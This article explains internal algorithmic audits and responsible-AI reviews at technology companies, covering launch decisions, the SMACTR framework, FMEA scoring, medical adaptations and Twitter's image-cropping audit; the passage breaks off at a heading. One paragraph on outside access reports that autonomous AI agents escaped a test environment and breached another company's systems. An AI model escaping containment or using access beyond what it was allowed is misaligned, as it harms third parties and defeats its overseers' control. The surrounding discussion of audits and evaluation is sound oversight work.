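# Internal algorithmic audits and responsible-AI reviews at large technology companies

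## What an internal algorithmic audit is and who decides on a launch

An internal algorithmic audit is a structured check, by a company's own staff, of whether an AI system the company makes meets declared standards. These can be laws, technical requirements or the company's published ethical principles. Large technology companies run such audits, and looser processes they usually call responsible-AI reviews, mostly before releasing a product to the public. Managers and executives usually decide whether to release the product, not the staff who audit or review it. They decide under launch pressure, the commercial or competitive pressure to release a product by a certain date.

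### Audits, reviews and launch decisions

People use the word "audit" for very different activities. The list in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) includes tests by journalists who have no internal access to the system, checks by a company's own teams before release, and formal examinations by outsiders who have internal access and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

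Stricter definitions of an audit require a standard to check against and some separation between the auditor and the people who built the system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) starts from a software standard of the engineering association IEEE, which defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, specifications, procedures and the like. Some employees are independent enough to meet that definition. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts a check inside a company as an audit only if the auditors are adequately separate from the team that built the system, or if the audit process is distinct from engineering. Under this definition, an engineer who tests her own model for bias as part of building it is doing quality control, not an audit.

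An external audit is a check by people the company does not employ. Sources differ on how to classify outsiders who are paid by the company. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", which puts a consultancy hired by Google in the same category as Google's own staff. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses three labels: internal for employees, external for hired firms, and third-party for auditors the company did not hire. Classifying auditors by whether the company employs them is simplest, as long as one also asks who paid for the audit.

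A responsible-AI review is a company's process for assessing the ethical, safety and social risks of an AI product or deal. It can contain an audit, but much of it is advice. The Institute of Internal Auditors distinguishes assurance from advice in its position paper on corporate governance. Assurance is a statement about how something compares with established criteria, while an advisory service helps the organisation without making such a statement. For example, a reviewer gives assurance by reporting that a model's error rate for women exceeds the company's limit, and gives advice by suggesting that the team drop a feature. Lam and colleagues make a similar distinction between an external audit, which must reach a result such as pass or fail, and an impact assessment, which can end in an open-ended list of risks.

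A manager who launches after a failed check has to answer a written finding, whereas they could decline advice as one option among several. This distinction is less clear when the standard is vague. If the rule is only to avoid unfair bias, the reviewer must first decide how large a difference between groups is unfair, and a product team can dispute that decision as one more opinion.

In a launch review, someone approves a product for release, orders changes or holds it back. A company may combine this with the responsible-AI review in one meeting, but identifying the risks is a separate task from deciding whether to go ahead despite them.

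### From outside audits to internal ones

Most of the early, well-known audits of algorithms came from researchers and journalists. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) covers 62 audits of systems in public use. Of these, 29 mainly concerned distortion, such as a search engine that favours certain news outlets, and 21 concerned discrimination. The auditors could use only what they had access to, so some collected outputs automatically, some wrote programs that impersonated users, and some paid real users to try the system.

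*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known example, tested three commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap of that size. If darker-skinned women made up a fifth of a test set, and a system failed on 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everyone else, its overall error rate would be under 8%.

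*Gender Shades* led to real improvements in the systems on sale, according to Birhane and colleagues, and helped establish algorithm auditing as a field. It also shows the weakness of external audits, since the products were already on the market. Raji and colleagues' main complaint about such audits is that they tend to come after deployment, when the system has already harmed people.

Google and Microsoft both published AI principles in 2018, and Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued similar statements. Critics called the principles vague and pointed out that they offered almost no way to hold companies to them. The industry had no proven method for applying a principle such as fairness to a decision about a particular product.

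Raji and colleagues proposed internal audits in which a company treats its own principles as the standard and tests each product against them during development. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages. They described the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and as the opposite of the usual pace of AI development, which means it would conflict with launch dates.

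### Access and independence

The case for using insiders is that they can see more of a system than outsiders can. Raji and colleagues explain that external auditors can usually obtain only a model's outputs, for example through an API, an interface that lets other software send it queries. They usually cannot see the training data or intermediate versions of the model, which are often trade secrets. Employees can examine both, read the design documents and interview the engineers, all before release. Employment does not guarantee this access, however, and *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) adds the condition that no gatekeeper inside the company restricts what the auditors may look at.

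Insiders lack independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements may draw on inside access but are less credible than an outsider's, while outsiders may have no conflict of interest but see too little to judge the risk. They also describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. People disagree about how far rules and reporting lines can protect employees from such pressure.

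How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors by training small neural networks to do three audit tasks. They varied how far each network could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make and how large the network was.

- In the first task the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and more computing power helped more than a deeper view of the model.
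- In the second the auditor had to notice when a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive.
- In the third the auditor looked for lies in the replies of four large language models. Access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit.

The first result fits the success of *Gender Shades*, which needed many photographs but no access to the code. The second is more worrying for external audits, because it means outsiders are weakest against a company that has something to hide. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers trained for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial products. The experiment also didn't measure the value of design documents or internal logs, which are a large part of what an employee can see.

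Outside access can be narrow, as a recent incident at OpenAI shows. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

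Since the autumn of 2026, some AI developers have tried using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and will publish its own risk assessments. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out conditions for an evaluator's credibility: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie payment to its findings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged.

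The timing of a review matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing applies to any reviewer.

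### From proposal to launch

Suppose a company plans a tool that ranks job applicants for employers. A product manager writes a proposal that names the customers and the intended use. This is the easiest time for a reviewer to act, because nobody has written code or promised a date. The reviewer can question the whole idea, or ask for a rule that the tool may never reject an applicant without a human decision.

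The engineers then train a model on past hiring decisions. A reviewer with inside access can ask where those records came from and test an early version. If she finds that the tool ranks women below men with the same experience, she writes up the finding, and the team answers with a plan. The team can retrain the model, remove the inputs that cause the difference, or offer the tool only for jobs where the difference does not appear.

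No plan removes all the risk, so someone has to accept what remains, which means releasing the product knowing the risk and answering for the result. In most companies, the reviewer does not have the authority to do this. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggests that responsibility at a big technology company would start with the manager of the individual AI product, pass through the managers of broader product areas, and end with a top executive such as the chief technology officer.

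Escalation means moving a decision up that ladder. It happens when the reviewer and the product manager cannot agree, or when the remaining risk is larger than the manager has authority to accept. The vice-president who receives the case may well decide to launch anyway, but the choice is now the vice-president's, and there is normally a record that he or she knew of the problem. It therefore matters a good deal whether a reviewer can escalate on her own or needs the consent of the manager she disagrees with.

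By the time of the launch review, the company may have announced a date and signed its first customers. The finding about women applicants, which might have delayed the project by a week at the proposal stage, could now prevent the launch. After release, a reviewer can still ask for monitoring or withdrawal, but by then the errors affect real applicants.

The three lines model is a standard scheme for these roles in corporate governance. The first line is the managers who build and sell the product and own its risks. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those managers, and a responsible-AI team's duties usually place it here. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board of directors whether the controls work. The board sets how much risk the company is willing to take. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA),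 the second line is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. The third line stays independent partly by not taking management's decisions, so even a very independent internal auditor would report on a launch rather than forbid it. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page records a new version of the model from July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that it kept the core structure. Schuett found in 2022 that the big technology companies did not mention the model in their US securities filings, although all of them seemed to have an internal audit function. He also found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk.

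### The possible outcomes of a review

Companies seldom publish the product-specific work of their internal audit teams, as Birhane and colleagues observe, so outsiders rarely see how a review ended. The evidence tends to come from company statements, leaked documents and former employees, and each possible outcome needs a different kind of proof.

| Outcome | What happened | What would establish it |
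|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | The reviewers accepted the product and the company released it as it stood | A dated review record for the released version; the launch alone proves nothing, because an unreviewed product would look the same |
| Approved with changes | The team altered the product because of the review, and then released it | The written finding, and versions from before and after that differ on that point |
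| Restricted | The company released the product only to some customers or for some uses | The access rules or contract terms, and a record that ties them to the review |
| Delayed | The company postponed the release until the team met a condition | The original date, the later date and the reviewers' condition |
| Refused | Someone with authority decided against the product or deal on the ground of its risks | The decision and its reason; companies also drop products that would not sell |
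| Overruled | A decision-maker received a negative finding and released the product anyway | The finding, proof that it reached the decision-maker before release, and a release that left the problem in place |
| Bypassed | The product reached users before a required review had taken place | The rule in force at the time, the date of first use, and a review that is missing or carries a later date |

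One product can fall under two of these headings, for instance when a company holds it back for months and then releases it to a few customers. An overruled review is the hardest to prove. A former employee may know that colleagues objected but not what the executive read or what the team fixed in the last week before launch. A manager may also soften a finding before it reaches the executive. An executive who then approves the launch has not strictly overruled the reviewers, having never seen their original finding, and the evidence has to show who changed the text. Even proof that an executive overruled a review does not show that the decision was bad, because the executive may have had the authority to accept the risk and sound reasons for doing so.

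## The SMACTR audit framework, step by step

Raji and colleagues wrote SMACTR for companies that have already decided to audit an AI product and need a method. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, where an artifact is a document. Auditors start while the product is in development, and every stage adds documents so that someone can later work out who decided what. Andrew Smart of Google and Inioluwa Deborah Raji contributed equally to the paper. Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Google. The other Google authors included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had left the company by February 2021.

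Raji and colleagues want a fixed procedure because people tend to distrust a result that depends on an auditor's judgement. They cite international surveys of tax compliance, in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the best ways to get companies to respect the outcome. This evidence applies somewhat less well to internal audits, since a tax authority can also penalise a company that ignores it.

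### What the framework borrows from other industries

Commercial airlines have about one accident per two million flights, which Raji and colleagues credit to decades of joint effort by manufacturers, airlines and regulators. They borrow three tools from aerospace: checklists, traceability, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing possible failures and ranking them by risk. They also note that competing business interests can undermine even this industry's standards, citing the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

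A checklist reminds designers of questions and unusual cases they might otherwise miss. People may tick the boxes without thinking, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions. For example, an engineer should have to describe how she assessed a risk. Traceability means that one can follow each part of a design back to a requirement, and each requirement back to its source. AI developers find this hard because they often cannot say where all of a large data set came from, and nobody can identify a requirement by inspecting the millions of numbers inside a trained model.

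The design history file comes from the medical-device industry. US federal law requires device makers to follow "design controls", documented procedures which ensure that the finished device suits its intended use and that the maker has anticipated and reduced the risks. Makers record the evidence in the design history file, which they must keep up to date. The controls vary in strictness with the device's intended use. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. The same reasoning applies to software, because the same algorithm can do more harm when it is used to find tumours than when it is used to find cats in photographs.

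In finance, internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to a company's information, records and people, and the head of internal audit decides how they work and how much evidence they need. SMACTR depends on this access more than on anything else it borrows, because most of its stages begin with someone handing over a document or agreeing to an interview.

Raji and colleagues admit that the transfer is not perfect. Aerospace and device companies plan their products in long, heavily documented phases, while AI teams work in quick iterations and may never write their requirements down. The law also requires device makers to keep a design history file, whereas an AI company that adopted SMACTR would keep one by choice and could stop.

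### How FMEA ranks failures

In an FMEA, analysts break a product or process into its functions or steps and ask how each could go wrong. Every answer is a failure mode. For each one they write down the effect, the cause and the control that might catch it, and they give scores from 1 to 10. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe a version with scales from the car industry. A severity of 10 is the worst effect and an occurrence of 10 the most likely failure. The detection scale runs the other way, with 10 for a failure that the controls are least likely to catch. Analysts multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number:

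risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The highest possible result is 1,000. Here is an invented example for a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

| Failure mode (invented) | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera never fires for people who smile with closed lips | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 |
| The booth keeps photographs it should have deleted | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
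| The camera fires two seconds late | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |

The team would start with the closed-lip smiles, partly because that failure has a detection score of 7. Engineers who test the booth on each other may never notice it. If the team recruited testers who smile in different ways, and the detection score fell to 2, the risk priority number would drop to 60 without any change to the model. The lower number is reasonable in a sense, since a failure the team will catch before launch is less dangerous, but the team still has to fix it.

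Multiplying the scores can also rank a rare but deadly fault too low. A fault with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 3 scores only 30, so a team that followed the ranking blindly would deal with the late camera first. The detection scale is also easy to reverse by mistake. An earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), prints it the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be caught. With that scale, the formula would move the failures that are hardest to detect down the list.

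In SMACTR, auditors begin the FMEA at the mapping stage, use it to decide what to test, and revise it as the test results come in. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used FMEA to examine ethical risks in AI products at production scale.

### Scoping and mapping a photo booth

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds custom AI systems for clients. Its five AI principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras. The auditors and the people who build the product each do part of the work.

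| Stage | Auditors write | Product and engineering teams write | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Statement of AI principles, product requirements document | |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map, interview report | Existing design documents | FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Checklist | Model card, datasheet | |
| Testing | Adversarial test results, ethical risk chart | | |
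| Reflection | Summary report | | Mitigation plan, design history file |

Scoping defines the purpose of the audit. The auditors do little with the system itself. They read the product requirements, confirm which principles apply, list the intended uses, and look for similar products, inside the company or at competitors, that have already caused problems.

In the ethical review, auditors ask who the product is likely to affect and how. Developers build their own assumptions into a system without noticing, so Raji and colleagues want the reviewers to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups. They suggest a board modelled on those that protect human subjects in medical research. They also suggest asking people who have given a first opinion whether they might later have reason to regret it.

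The social impact assessment feeds into this review. It covers the social, economic and cultural harms that the system could cause and how severe they would be, which depends heavily on where customers will use it. For the photo booth, the auditors expect little worse than annoyed customers and a booth that does not work for some people.

At the mapping stage, the auditors find out who is building the product and what already exists. They draw up a stakeholder map that records who worked on what and who helped with the audit, so that a later investigator knows whom to contact. They also map how the product is developed and, if it has more than one model, how the models fit together.

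The interviews with engineers and other staff are the least technical part of the framework. Raji and colleagues borrow from ethnography, the close observation of how a group of people works. They reason that separate teams can each make a sensible decision, about a data set for instance, and still produce a bad system when those decisions are combined. Interviewers should also listen for what the team's measurements leave out. A team may have chosen to accept more missed cases to reduce false alarms, which is a choice about values even if everyone involved thought of it as tuning.

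The first FMEA for the photo booth shows that the product's design excludes some people, a problem that the word "inconvenience" had hidden. The failures would mainly affect people from cultures with different norms about smiling, people who want a serious portrait, and people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people.

### Artifact collection and a mistake about CelebA

Before testing, the auditors use a checklist to confirm that the product team has produced all the documents it should have. Often it hasn't, or the documents are scattered across several teams. Raji and colleagues allow the auditors to demand missing documents after the fact or to write them themselves. Writing them is practical but weakens the audit, because the auditors then assess the system partly from their own account of it.

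The two most important documents are the model card and the datasheet. In a model card, developers describe how they built a model, what they assumed, what the model is for, how they evaluated it and how it performs for different groups of people. A colleague who wants to use the model in another product can then judge whether it is suitable. A datasheet is the equivalent for a data set, named after the sheets that electronics manufacturers publish on the operating characteristics and recommended uses of their components. Whoever fills it in has to answer questions such as how the data were collected, whether they relate to people and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting them.

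The smile detector's model card mentions a possible misuse, treating a smile as proof that a person is happy. The datasheet describes CelebA, a public set of 202,599 face images on which Company X built the detector. Raji and colleagues cite *Diversity in Faces*, an IBM Research paper by Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), for the dataset's demographics. Gender looks fairly balanced, with 58.1% of the faces labelled female, but 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger.

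Raji and colleagues swapped the figures for skin type, printing 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned. Merler and colleagues give 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. *Beyond Skin Tone*, a later study (2023), supports that direction, reporting a skew towards light skin in a data set derived from CelebA. Even in the right order, the exact percentages deserve some caution, because Merler and colleagues warn that "darker" and "lighter" do not mean the same thing in every data set they compare.

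This slip would matter in a real audit, because a datasheet helps only if someone has checked it against the data. Company X's eventual remedy is to add pictures of underrepresented people to the training data. An engineer who trusted the printed percentages would collect more light-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. The auditors would probably also test hardest for failures in the wrong group.

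### Testing

The auditors do most of their active work at this stage, using the FMEA to decide where to begin. The work varies greatly between products. In adversarial testing, they choose inputs that might make the system fail instead of measuring its performance on a random sample. Security researchers sometimes fool image models by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. Raji and colleagues mean something broader, which includes ordinary inputs from people the developers may have overlooked. They pay particular attention to combinations of traits, such as gender and skin type, which *Gender Shades* had tested.

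"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" proposes testing the photo booth with counterfactual examples, in which one feature of an image changes while the rest stays the same. An auditor could start with an image of a face that the booth recognises as smiling, change only the skin tone, and check whether the camera still takes a photo.

An overall error rate is no substitute for this, and the smaller the affected group, the less the rate reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector makes mistakes with 4% of the photographs for 95% of customers, and with 20% for the remaining 5%. The overall error rate is

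0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.8% + 1.0% = 4.8%

If the product requirements allowed a 5% error rate, the booth would pass. In a test with one photograph from each of 1,000 customers, the engineers would see 48 mistakes, 38 of them involving the majority. Somebody looking through the mistakes could easily conclude that they were spread across everyone. The auditors would find the problem only if they calculated the error rate for each group separately, which requires knowing which photographs belong to which group.

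In the paper's fictional example, the auditors find worse performance for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. They also identify a privacy risk, because face images are biometric data. They enter both risks in the ethical risk chart and rate each one high, mid or low, based on its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often a failure occurred in the adversarial tests, and severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. Unlike the risk priority number, the chart does not account for how hard a failure is to detect, so a fault that customers would never notice, such as photographs that stay on a server too long, gets no extra weight.

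Using adversarial tests to estimate likelihood is also questionable. Auditors design these tests to find failures, so the share of tests that fail may be far higher than the share of ordinary customers who have a problem. The chart needs an estimate of how common the inputs that cause failures will be in real use.

### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles they confirmed at the start and update the risk analysis. Raji and colleagues stress that designers and users think about a system differently. The designer has an ideal version in mind, while users may use it in ways nobody planned, and their data may not resemble the training data. Auditors should include any misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee.

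The auditors and engineers then write a mitigation plan together. For the photo booth it might contain the following measures:

- The engineers train a new version on more varied faces before release.
- Company X describes a smile as a good pose for a photograph and makes no claim about the customer's feelings.
- The automatic trigger is off by default, and a customer has to switch it on.
- A notice tells customers how the company stores their faces and asks for consent.

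Only the first of these conditions is about the model. The default setting is important because it lets a customer whose smile the detector misses still take a picture in the normal way. Once Company X has met the conditions, it could approve the project.

All the documents go into an algorithmic design history file, which Raji and colleagues adapted from the design history file used for medical devices. It should let a reader reconstruct the main decisions and show that the product's benefits outweigh the risks the audit identified. The audit team summarizes it in a report for the people who decide whether to launch the product.

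### The child-abuse screening tool

Company X's other client wants software to help screen for child abuse. Raji and colleagues base the case loosely on real tools that researchers and journalists had studied at length. The auditors go through the same stages and write the same documents, but at the scoping stage they can already see that a poor model could lead to a child's death or the needless separation of a family.

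The FMEA links these harms to the two kinds of error. False positives overwhelm the staff and may break up families that could have recovered. A false negative may mean that a child who could have been rescued is injured or killed. The auditors would test the model on a range of profiles, varying the details that correlate with vulnerable groups, to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. Privacy is also a more serious problem than in the photo booth, because the records concern children.

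Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. This hardly matters in a photo booth, where the errors are a missed smile and an unwanted picture. In the screening tool, both errors violate Company X's safety principle, and auditors can't determine from that principle or the FMEA scores how many unnecessary investigations are acceptable to find one more child in danger.

Raji and colleagues conclude that Company X might stall or cancel the project at the reflection stage, after the tests. It would have to look further into the ethics of the whole idea and ask whether its team can carry out the mitigation plan. Company X could raise the same doubts months earlier, in the ethical review at the scoping stage.

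### What the framework leaves open

Raji and colleagues explicitly leave out how a company should choose which systems to audit. They consider that choice equally important and say it depends on the industry, the case and the audit team's resources. They also allow a lighter version of SMACTR where a full one seems excessive. Leaving out the selection process is sensible for a first proposal, but it means a company could follow the framework faithfully for some products, such as a photo booth, without ever applying it to the product that needs it most.

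Raji and colleagues acknowledge the problem of setting thresholds. If auditors find that a model works less well for one group, the engineers will want to know how close to equal its performance has to be. Safety engineers usually define how much risk they will tolerate, and Raji and colleagues hope that people will develop similar standards for ethical risks. Until then, SMACTR provides no standard for deciding whether the invented booth's error rates of 4% and 20% are too far apart.

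SMACTR does not require a company to act on an audit's findings. The auditors present them to the leadership and the product team, and the findings can "inform" a decision to abandon the product, but executives can still launch it under the framework. Raji and colleagues hope that a thorough process will earn enough trust for people to act on the findings, though they concede that internal auditors share the company's interests.

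The paper's two cases are hypothetical, so they cannot show whether that hope is realistic. The supplement works through the photo booth example with sample documents, but it leaves out the experimental results, interview transcripts, design history file and summary report, which would have recorded what an audit found and what managers were told. The paper explains how to carry out an audit and gives good reasons for each step, but it contains no evidence that companies that follow the steps release safer products.

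### Tests of FMEA and system-theoretic process analysis

Later researchers have tested parts of the engineering approach. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced each participant to FMEA and a second method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and asked how each method might apply to a system the participant had assessed before.

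STPA starts from the losses that the people affected want to avoid. Analysts then draw the system as a set of controllers, which can be people, teams or software, with the instructions they give and the feedback they receive. For each instruction, the analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. They call each dangerous case an "unsafe control action" and look for its possible causes. FMEA is good at finding a part or step that fails, while STPA can also find problems that arise when every part works as intended but the parts interact badly.

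The participants agreed strongly that both methods would bring structure to work that many of them did by brainstorming. They were less sure about scoring. One research scientist said that you often cannot tell whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely, which is a serious problem for a formula that multiplies by likelihood. Another doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions, since the functions have no clear boundaries inside it. A product manager thought both methods were very different from the companies' engineering culture and would require new kinds of staff and different incentives.

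These were first impressions, formed after an introduction of about five minutes to each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. Rismani and colleagues also point out that an FMEA of software that classifies people's gender might make it slightly safer, but would not answer the objection that nobody should automate gender classification at all. More training in the method would not remove this limit. In SMACTR, the ethical review has to address that objection.

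The second study, by Rismani and colleagues, went further and carried out the analyses on text-to-image systems, which generate pictures from a written description. They applied both methods without adapting them to ethics. They drew on workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such systems, and published documents. They examined the process around the model, so they could work without knowing much about the model itself.

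| Part of the process | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with input and output filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the finished product | 11 | 9 |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the training data had clear social or ethical implications. Some were well known, such as a filter that lets sexual images through. Others were new to the researchers. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign-language text could also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised communities. The finished model would then be less useful to artists from those communities.

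One of the unsafe control actions identified through STPA was a responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late to be built in. FMEA had missed this because it examined the filters and not the relations between the teams. SMACTR's interviews might uncover such a delay, but its FMEA probably wouldn't if the analysts listed only the technical steps.

The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the workshops and interviews. That is little work for a large company, though a complete analysis of a real product would take longer.

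The study shows that the methods can identify plausible ethical risks, but it is weaker evidence that they find the right ones. Nobody compared the lists with what an experienced reviewer would have written in the same time without either method. Most of the predicted failures had not happened yet, so the researchers could check their findings only against existing literature. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They called the work a proof of concept and warned that analysts in a company that rewards fast launches may apply the methods less carefully. No product team changed a product as a result. Smart, one of SMACTR's two lead authors, co-wrote both studies with other Google researchers, so a fully independent test would still be valuable.

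### Use and adaptation since 2020

No large technology company appears to have publicly documented putting one of its own products through all five stages of SMACTR, though some may have done so privately. The closest thing to a complete trial is a student thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Auditing Algorithms* (2020), which applies the framework to RobBERT, a Dutch language model adapted to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The thesis concludes that internal audits could become part of software development and help to detect harmful behaviour early. A student project can try out the framework's documents and tests, but it can't show whether managers with a launch date would act on the findings.

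The clearest adoption of the framework has been in medicine. Liu, Glocker and colleagues adapted it for clinical AI in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), with comments from Raji. They made auditing a joint responsibility of the developers and the hospitals or clinicians who use the system. This change is important because hospitals are responsible for protecting patients and aren't selling the system.

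Lauren Oakden-Rayner, one of the authors, also led an audit of a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes a test with 200 fractures and 200 normal cases. The model scored 0.994 and five radiologists scored 0.969 on a measure of how reliably they ranked fractures above normal X-rays, where 1 is perfect. Those scores might have persuaded a hospital to buy the model straight away.

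The audit nevertheless found barriers to clinical use, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), which reprints an editorial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. One was that the model caught a smaller share of fractures at the cut-off chosen in advance. A model can rank X-rays very well and still miss fractures if the cut-off is in the wrong place. The researchers also identified conditions under which the model failed repeatedly. These findings are evidence for the idea behind SMACTR's testing stage, that auditors should keep looking for problems after a good average result. But the study took place before clinical use and did not test the rest of the framework.

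The adaptation has not made thorough audits routine, even in medicine. Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025). Most of the radiologists' AI projects had not reached full clinical use. They usually monitored the AI by going back and comparing its results with radiologists' reports by hand. Their main complaints were that they lacked resources and were unsure how to monitor so many different products.

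Generative models make some of SMACTR's steps harder. Scoping starts from an intended use, and a chatbot or image generator has thousands. Participants in the 2022 interviews had already asked Rismani and colleagues how FMEA or STPA could work for a system without a defined application. A company can audit each product built on a model separately, as Rismani and colleagues did when they followed an artist through one task, but it would then have to do fifty audits for a model used in fifty products.

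Recent proposals address parts of this problem, though they are not versions of SMACTR. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe something close to an automated design history file. Software records each data set, training run, evaluation and release in a log that reveals later tampering. The log also holds approvals and waivers, so a reader can see who allowed a model to proceed and when. Ojewale and colleagues have published working code. The log is a clear improvement on a folder of documents, because a product manager could hardly add a missing approval after the launch without leaving a trace. It would still depend on people entering their real reasons for a waiver.

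*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers from eBay and Microsoft Research, concentrates on testing. In its workflow, a human auditor looks for prompts that lead a generative model to produce harmful output, while AI agents suggest scenarios, point out possible failures and draft the report. Another agent combines the findings from many sessions, and the company's staff decide which findings need attention. This could help auditors cover far more uses than they could think of alone. It also creates a new risk, because an agent that fails to recognise a harm will neither suggest a test for it nor flag it in the results.

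## Twitter's audit of its image-cropping algorithm

From January 2018, Twitter used a machine-learning model to choose which part of a photo to show as a preview in users' timelines. In September 2020, users complained that the previews favoured white faces. Twitter's own researchers then audited the model, and the company published the results in May 2021, including the unflattering ones. Few companies have documented an internal algorithmic audit of a major product so fully, although this audit began long after the product's launch.

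### The complaints and the test before launch

The complaint that spread came from Colin Madland, a white doctoral student who wanted to show that the video service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from a call. When Madland posted a picture of the two of them, Twitter's preview showed only Madland, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*. Other users ran their own tests. Höppner (2020), in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, describes how the programmer Tony Arcieri uploaded large collages of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the previews consistently hid Obama.

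There had probably been an earlier warning. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) mentions an article by the news site VentureBeat with a picture of two women and two men. The preview cut off both women's heads. The article was apparently one from January 2019 with predictions by four AI researchers, including Rumman Chowdhury, who later ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team.

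NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reported that Twitter first replied that its testing had found no "evidence of racial or gender bias" but that it had more analysis to do. The company explained the test on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Before launch, staff had put two faces into one image and recorded which one the model selected. They compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, in 200 trials for each pair of groups. Twitter called its failure to publish this test "an oversight".

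The test was too small to reliably detect the problem it was meant to find. In 200 trials, chance can easily move the result almost seven percentage points from an even split. The later audit found an overall gap of about four points between white and Black people, so a test of this size would usually have missed it, even with similar pictures. Shen and colleagues offer another explanation, that people used the cropping tool in ways the testers had not foreseen, and both explanations may be true.

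### How the model chose a crop

Saliency is a measure of how strongly part of an image attracts people's gaze. Twitter trained its model on three public data sets of where people looked when shown a picture, and used the predictions to crop photos in four steps:

1. The software divided the image into a grid, and the model gave each point a saliency score.
2. The software picked the point with the highest score.
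3. If the scores on the left and right were almost symmetrical, it cropped around the centre.
4. Otherwise it trimmed either the width or the height and kept the highest-scoring point inside the frame.

Twitter cropped photos to keep them a consistent size and fit more tweets on the screen. The procedure did not refer to race or gender, so an engineer reading the code would have had little reason to expect its results to differ by either.

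### The paired-image test

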